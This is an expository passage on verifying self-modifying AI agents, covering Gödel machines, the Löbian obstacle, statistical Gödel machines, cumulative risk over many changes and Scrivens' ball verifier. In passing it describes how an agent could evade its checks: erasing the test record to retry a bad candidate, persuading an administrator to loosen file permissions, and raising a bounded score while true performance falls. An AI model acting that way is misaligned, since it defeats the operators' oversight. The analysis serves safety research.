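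Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions for accepting a modification. The new model's error on separate validation data must be lower by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ bounds how far the validation error can be from the true error for any permitted model. The new model must also stay within a capacity cap that depends on the number of training examples. The designers have to fix the permitted models and the thresholds before they look at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted modification then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so

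$$\text{number of accepted modifications}\;\leq\;\frac{R(h_0)-R^*}{\tau},$$

where $R(h_0)$ is the error of the first model and $R^*$ the lowest error possible under the cap. If the agent starts at 30%, the best possible error is 10% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 modifications.

Under this rule, an agent with a fixed cap eventually stops changing its model, so the verifier eventually has a fixed program to examine. But as with a cap on mind changes, the operators may not know when the agent has made its last change. After the twelfth modification, there may be eight more or none. The rule also selects for a low error rate, so the final version could still be unsafe.

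## Certifying an agent at each change, and the risk that accumulates

If an agent replaces its code faster than the verifier can check it, every verdict can be correct but arrive after the version it covers has been replaced. The natural remedy is to check each new version before it runs. If every check is correct, no unsafe version acts, even though nobody knows in advance what the agent will become. Each check has to start from the state in which the previous version left the world, or it would miss accidents like the one with the two valves.

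### The uncertified window

Gumbau Mezquita considers a verifier that can check any single version of an agent but takes time $\tau$ to do so. If a new version starts acting as soon as its code exists, it acts without a verdict for at least $\tau$, a period known as the *uncertified window*. Because checking takes time, it follows directly that an agent that doesn't wait for the verdict has such a window after every change (his Proposition 2).

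Suppose a trading agent rewrites itself at noon and the check takes an hour. If the new version makes a ruinous trade at 12:20, a correct verdict at one o'clock comes too late. With a limiting verifier, the agent may run without a final verdict until its next rewrite, because a "safe" verdict on "never performs $H$" is always provisional.

The agent can instead stop after each rewrite and wait for the check to finish. If it rewrites itself after every ten minutes of work and each check takes an hour, it works only a seventh of the time. Some agents, such as one flying an aircraft, can't stop safely. Operators can avoid both problems by leaving the old version in charge while the verifier examines the new version's code. No uncertified version then runs, and the only drawback is that the improvement arrives an hour late.

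The drawback is much greater if the verifier may never finish. When safety is not confirmable, a sound gate has to hold back some safe programs forever. An agent waiting for approval of such a program will stay stopped, or keep running its old version, forever. The operators can reject the change after a time limit, such as a week, and let the agent propose another. But they then lose every safe change that takes longer to verify. Keeping the old version can also be risky, for example if the rejected change would have closed a security hole.

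### Predicting whether safety survives the next change

Nobody would have to wait if an algorithm could tell from the present version whether the next one will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 7 concerns a question of this kind. Let $P$ be the required property and $\Phi$ the rule that turns each version into its successor. The theorem has four conditions:

- A program that never gives any output lacks $P$.
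- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- The successor of a program that never gives any output also lacks $P$.
- At least one program has $P$ while its successor lacks it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program $x$ whether $\Phi(x)$ has $P$ exactly when $x$ does.

The earlier rule that adds 2 to every output shows how the proof works. A program has the required property if it gives at least one output and never outputs 7. Given any program $e$, we write a program $x_e$ that first runs $e$ and, if $e$ halts, outputs 5 on every input. If $e$ never halts, neither $x_e$ nor its successor gives any output, so both lack the property. If $e$ halts, $x_e$ has the property, but its successor outputs 7 and lacks it. So $x_e$ and its successor have the same status exactly when $e$ never halts, and an algorithm that could decide whether a program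 and its successor have the same status would solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita's main proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status as its successor".

From this he derives Corollary 4, which makes two claims. The first is that no algorithm can take a version already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. He calls this immediate, but it doesn't follow. The hard part of the proof is finding out whether $x_e$ is safe. Once we know it is, we know that $e$ halts and that the successor outputs 7.

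The claim fails even for the rule he uses to show that his conditions can be met. In that example, $P$ is "gives an output on every input", and $\Phi$ removes every output except the one for input 0. No successor has $P$, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct about the successor of every safe version.

However, the claim is true for the rule that adds 2, as a different construction proves. Given $e$, we write a program that outputs 5 on input $n$ if $e$ halts at exactly step $n$, and 0 otherwise. This program clearly gives an output on every input and never outputs 7. Its successor outputs 7 on some input if and only if $e$ halts, so an algorithm that could decide for all such programs whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

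### A change rule that keeps every version safe

The second claim in Corollary 4 is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only once the agent's behaviour has stopped changing. The agent whose outputs always stay even is already a counterexample, but that counterexample depends on the starting program. With a suitable change rule, the claim fails for every starting program.

The new rule adds 2 to every output and replaces any resulting 7 with 0. It also makes each successor output 0 on input 0 without running the old code, so there is always at least one output. Every successor then has the required property, whatever program it came from. If the first version outputs 5 on every input, later versions output 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on for input 1. The behaviour never stops changing, but a proof of a few lines certifies every future version.

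Theorem 7 doesn't cover this rule, because the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a rule restricted to a fixed set of permitted transformations may escape the theorem while somewhat limiting self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the corollary, which is too strong as stated in the preprint. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that if the change rule can turn safe programs into unsafe ones, no single algorithm can predict for every program whether its safety status will stay the same.

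Some safety rules restrict self-improvement more than others. One rule could let an agent rewrite everything except a final stage that filters its outputs. But the filter can stop only harm that it can detect in an output, and the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot remove or change the filter.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The standard for its first change is fixed. The agent starts with one program that acts in the world by whatever method the designer has chosen, and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, which could be the expected total reward over the agent's remaining life.

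The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it at a certain time yields more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

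If the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher continues and may find a better rewrite later. The utility of leaving the code alone includes that possibility. A proof that switching now is better therefore accounts for the later rewrites the searcher might find, so the machine doesn't greedily accept any small improvement. Each rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent (Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1).

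For safety, the axioms must also be true. An axiom that a bridge can carry ten tonnes may be consistent with the others even if the bridge can carry only five. The machine could then validly deduce that it should send an eight-tonne lorry across.

The utility function also has to exclude the harm we care about. Suppose success is worth 100, a catastrophe −1,000, and the present code is certain to earn 50. A rewrite with a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of 89. The machine would adopt it as soon as it found a valid proof of this benefit, even though the proof would not show that the rewrite is safe.

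The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements would be provable. He replies that the theorem concerns functions on infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. That is fair, but nothing guarantees that the searcher will find a useful proof in time. If it doesn't, the machine keeps its original code and its safety doesn't change.

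### Trusting a successor's proofs

A rewrite that keeps or replaces the proof searcher raises a further problem. Suppose an agent performs only actions that its axioms prove safe, and is considering handing over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To justify the handover in general, it would try to prove, for every action, that if the axioms prove the action safe, then it is safe.

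The logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" only if it can prove $S$. An agent that could prove, for every action, "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the Löbian obstacle: agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent.

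Several papers discuss ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It gives another solution too, and notes that the obstacle could amount to a restriction on which parts of its code an agent may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when combined with self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. According to *Embedded Agency*, results as of 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

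The obstacle arises when the agent must trust whatever its successor will prove, but not when the agent only has to prove something specific about the successor, such as that the output filter is still in place.

### Checks that the agent cannot edit

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the check where the agent can't change it. In Lu's protocol for dismissing a teacher, the learner can't edit the record of the teacher's answers or the test that decides whether enough is known. The finished program consists of the specified feature evaluator and a list of coefficients that the protocol has checked against the answers, so the protocol never has to verify arbitrary code written by the learner. Lu states that the model doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the protected parts.

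*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system freezes a candidate version, compares it with the current one on fresh data, and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. A *protected verification layer* contains the evaluator, access to the test data, the test's code, and a record of how much of the permitted risk the system has used. The agent can change its model, training procedure or task code, but not this layer.

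The record matters because an agent that could erase it could repeat a test until a bad candidate passed by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate, the candidate has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts. In an experiment with a program for numerical integration, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes. At the looser of two accuracy targets, when each candidate was screened on only eight pairs of results, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one accepted change that brought no improvement.

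The guarantee holds only if the layer works as described, and it covers only the score the layer measures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a construction in which every accepted update raises a bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose, for example, that after each update an agent solves one more tested task and two fewer untested ones. A protected evaluator would correctly measure progress on the tested tasks at every change while the agent got worse overall.

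Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor good enough to check a general AI system would have to be a general AI system too, with its own supervisor. But his theorem about such a chain assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, and a supervisor that can run any program doesn't have to. The supervisor may be fairly simple if the agent has to supply a proof of safety with each change, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. As he points out, the agent then can't carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity.

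Someone has to verify that the agent can't edit the check in practice. File permissions, for example, don't protect the check from an agent that can persuade an administrator to change them.

### How the risk adds up over many changes

A check that is almost always right may be good enough for one change but not for thousands. Suppose the check wrongly approves a fatal change with probability $a_n$ at change $n$, independently of all other changes. The agent survives $N$ changes with probability $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_N)$.

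Let the check improve with experience so that $a_n=1/(n+1)$. The first change is fatal with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and the 999th with probability 1/1,000. The probability of survival is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{N}{N+1}=\frac{1}{N+1},$$

which tends to zero. If the error rate falls faster, with $a_n=1/(n+1)^2$, the result is

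$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{n(n+2)}{(n+1)^2}=\frac{N+2}{2(N+1)},$$

which tends to one half.

| Changes $N$ | Survival if $a_n=1/(n+1)$ | Survival if $a_n=1/(n+1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |

In both cases the error rate converges to zero, so the check becomes arbitrarily reliable. Yet in the first case a fatal error is certain to happen eventually, while in the second the agent has an even chance of never suffering one. If errors are independent and every $a_n$ is below 1, the agent has a positive probability of surviving forever if and only if the sum of all the $a_n$ is finite. Convergence of the error rate to zero does not determine whether this sum is finite.

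The risks from all the changes can add up to a finite sum that is still too large. In the second case, most of the danger comes from the early changes. An agent that has survived ten changes has a 91.7% chance of surviving all the rest, so improving the early checks would help more than improving the late ones.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a blind spot in the verifier affects many changes at once. Suppose we draw a single random number between 0 and 1, and change $n$ is fatal if the number is below $1/(n+1)$. Each change has the same error rate as in the first case, but an agent that survives the first change survives them all, so its chance of survival is one half instead of zero. Even without independence, the probability of at least one fatal error is never greater than the sum of the $a_n$.

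Wu and colleagues use this fact to set a budget for all future changes. To keep the total probability of a wrong approval below 5%, they can allow test number $k$ an error probability of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

because these numbers add up to 0.05. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests need not be independent of one another. A "wrong approval" here means adopting a version that is no better than the current one on the chosen score, which may or may not be dangerous.

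Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the new version scores 0.05 higher on average. By a formula in Wu and colleagues' paper, about 9,500 fresh comparisons are enough for the first test to approve the new version with 90% probability. That number rises to about 20,100 for the 100th test and about 30,200 for the 10,000th. So in this setting an agent can make an unlimited number of approved improvements while the total risk stays bounded, provided that it keeps finding improvements of that size and someone can keep supplying fresh data.

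### Scrivens on bounded risk and unlimited change

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for a certain kind of gate. At step $n$ the system proposes a change to its parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects it. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks for

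$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty .$$

The first condition bounds the total risk, and the second means that the gate keeps accepting safe changes. The second condition depends on how many changes the gate accepts, not on how much they improve the system.

Theorem 1 is about gates that judge a change by a limited set of measured features. Its main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any range of feature values that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. The two distributions must also be close enough that their Rényi divergence is finite, and the risk must satisfy $\delta_n\leq c/n^p$ for some $p>1$. Under these assumptions, the second condition fails, and the expected number of accepted safe changes is finite.

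To prove this, Scrivens considers how much more common each feature value is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. A standard inequality, Hölder's, turns a limit on this ratio into

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\;\leq\;C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

with constants $C$ and $\beta<1$ that depend on how different the distributions are. In one example, the features of both groups follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. One can then take $\beta=2/3$ and $C\approx2.72$. With $\delta_n=1/n^2$, the gate accepts at most 0.027% of safe changes at step 1,000, and the bound shrinks like $n^{-4/3}$, which has a finite sum.

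Theorem 1 depends on its assumption about how fast the risk falls. Scrivens acknowledges that the proof fails for schedules such as $\delta_n=1/(n\ln^2 n)$, whose sum is finite but which fall more slowly than any power $n^{-p}$ with $p>1$. The best classifier may then meet both conditions. It does so for bell curves, because the ratio of $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ to $\delta_n$ grows faster than any power of $\ln n$, which makes the sum of the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ infinite. Since the designer chooses the schedule, Theorem 1 doesn't show that bounded risk and unlimited change are incompatible, even for overlapping features.

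Scrivens replies that such a gate would still accept very few changes in practice. Theorem 5 gives the exact maximum for $N$ proposals when the $\delta_n$ add up to a budget $B$. The best strategy is to spend the budget equally, with $\delta_n=B/N$ at every step. For the same bell curves and $B=1$, the ceiling on the sum of the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is as follows:

| Proposals $N$ | Maximum number of safe changes accepted | Share of safe changes accepted |
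|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.0087% |

The middle column assumes all the proposals are safe. A budget of 1 is already lenient, since it would allow about a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change if all the proposals were unsafe. Scrivens also reports that safe and unsafe changes were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart in three physical systems. At a distance of 0.1 standard deviations, the ceiling for a million proposals falls to about 1.6 accepted changes.

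Wu and colleagues' test avoids this ceiling because it collects more evidence about each later candidate. Enough fresh comparisons make good and bad candidates easy to tell apart, even if their results overlap heavily in a single comparison. Scrivens assumes that this overlap stays the same, or at least that the divergence remains bounded, which excludes evidence that grows without limit. Avoiding the ceiling therefore depends on whether more testing can reveal the harm. It can if a faulty version fails one test in twenty, but not if the harm appears only years after deployment.

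### A safe region around a verified version

Scrivens also describes a gate that never accepts an unsafe change and still accepts some safe ones. Suppose someone has verified a robot controller with parameters $\theta_0$ on a fixed list of routes, and it always keeps at least 2 metres away from every obstacle. Suppose also that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the robot's path by at most $4d$ metres. Any controller less than 0.5 away from $\theta_0$ then avoids all the obstacles on those routes. In general, with a safety margin $m$ and a sensitivity of at most $L$, the gate accepts $\theta$ exactly if

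$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert<\frac{m}{L}.$$

This *ball verifier* has $\delta_n=0$ at every step. If new proposals keep falling inside the ball with some fixed positive probability, the sum of the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is infinite, so both conditions hold. Scrivens concludes that designers should build safety gates on verification rather than classification. But a classifier could apply the same rule by using the distance from $\theta_0$ as a feature. Theorem 1 does not apply to the ball verifier because a range of this feature's values contains only safe changes, contrary to the overlap assumption.

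The agent can make infinitely many beneficial changes this way without improving very much, because all accepted versions stay inside one ball around the original. The robot's path therefore never moves more than 2 metres from where it started. Scrivens calculates how many training steps fit inside the ball for four neural networks of the kind used in language models. The number ranges from 11.6 for a toy two-layer network to 2.3 for a 28-layer one.

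The bound $L$ must also be correct. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens allowed changes to 147,456 parameters and called a change safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Fifty successes alone do not rule out a failure rate above 5%, so the claim of zero risk depends on $L$. Scrivens estimated $L$ from random probes and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin.

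With this estimate of $L$, $m/L$ would be about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All eight unsafe changes were more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. If any of them was within 97 of the centre, the estimate of $L$ was too low, and a ball of radius 97 would have admitted an unsafe change.

To let the agent move further, someone has to verify a new centre and measure its margin. Scrivens reports experiments with such chains of balls in a companion paper. The total risk stays at zero if every new centre comes with an exact proof. If the centres come with estimates that may be wrong, the chances of error add up from one ball to the next, and the agent's survival again depends on how fast those chances shrink.
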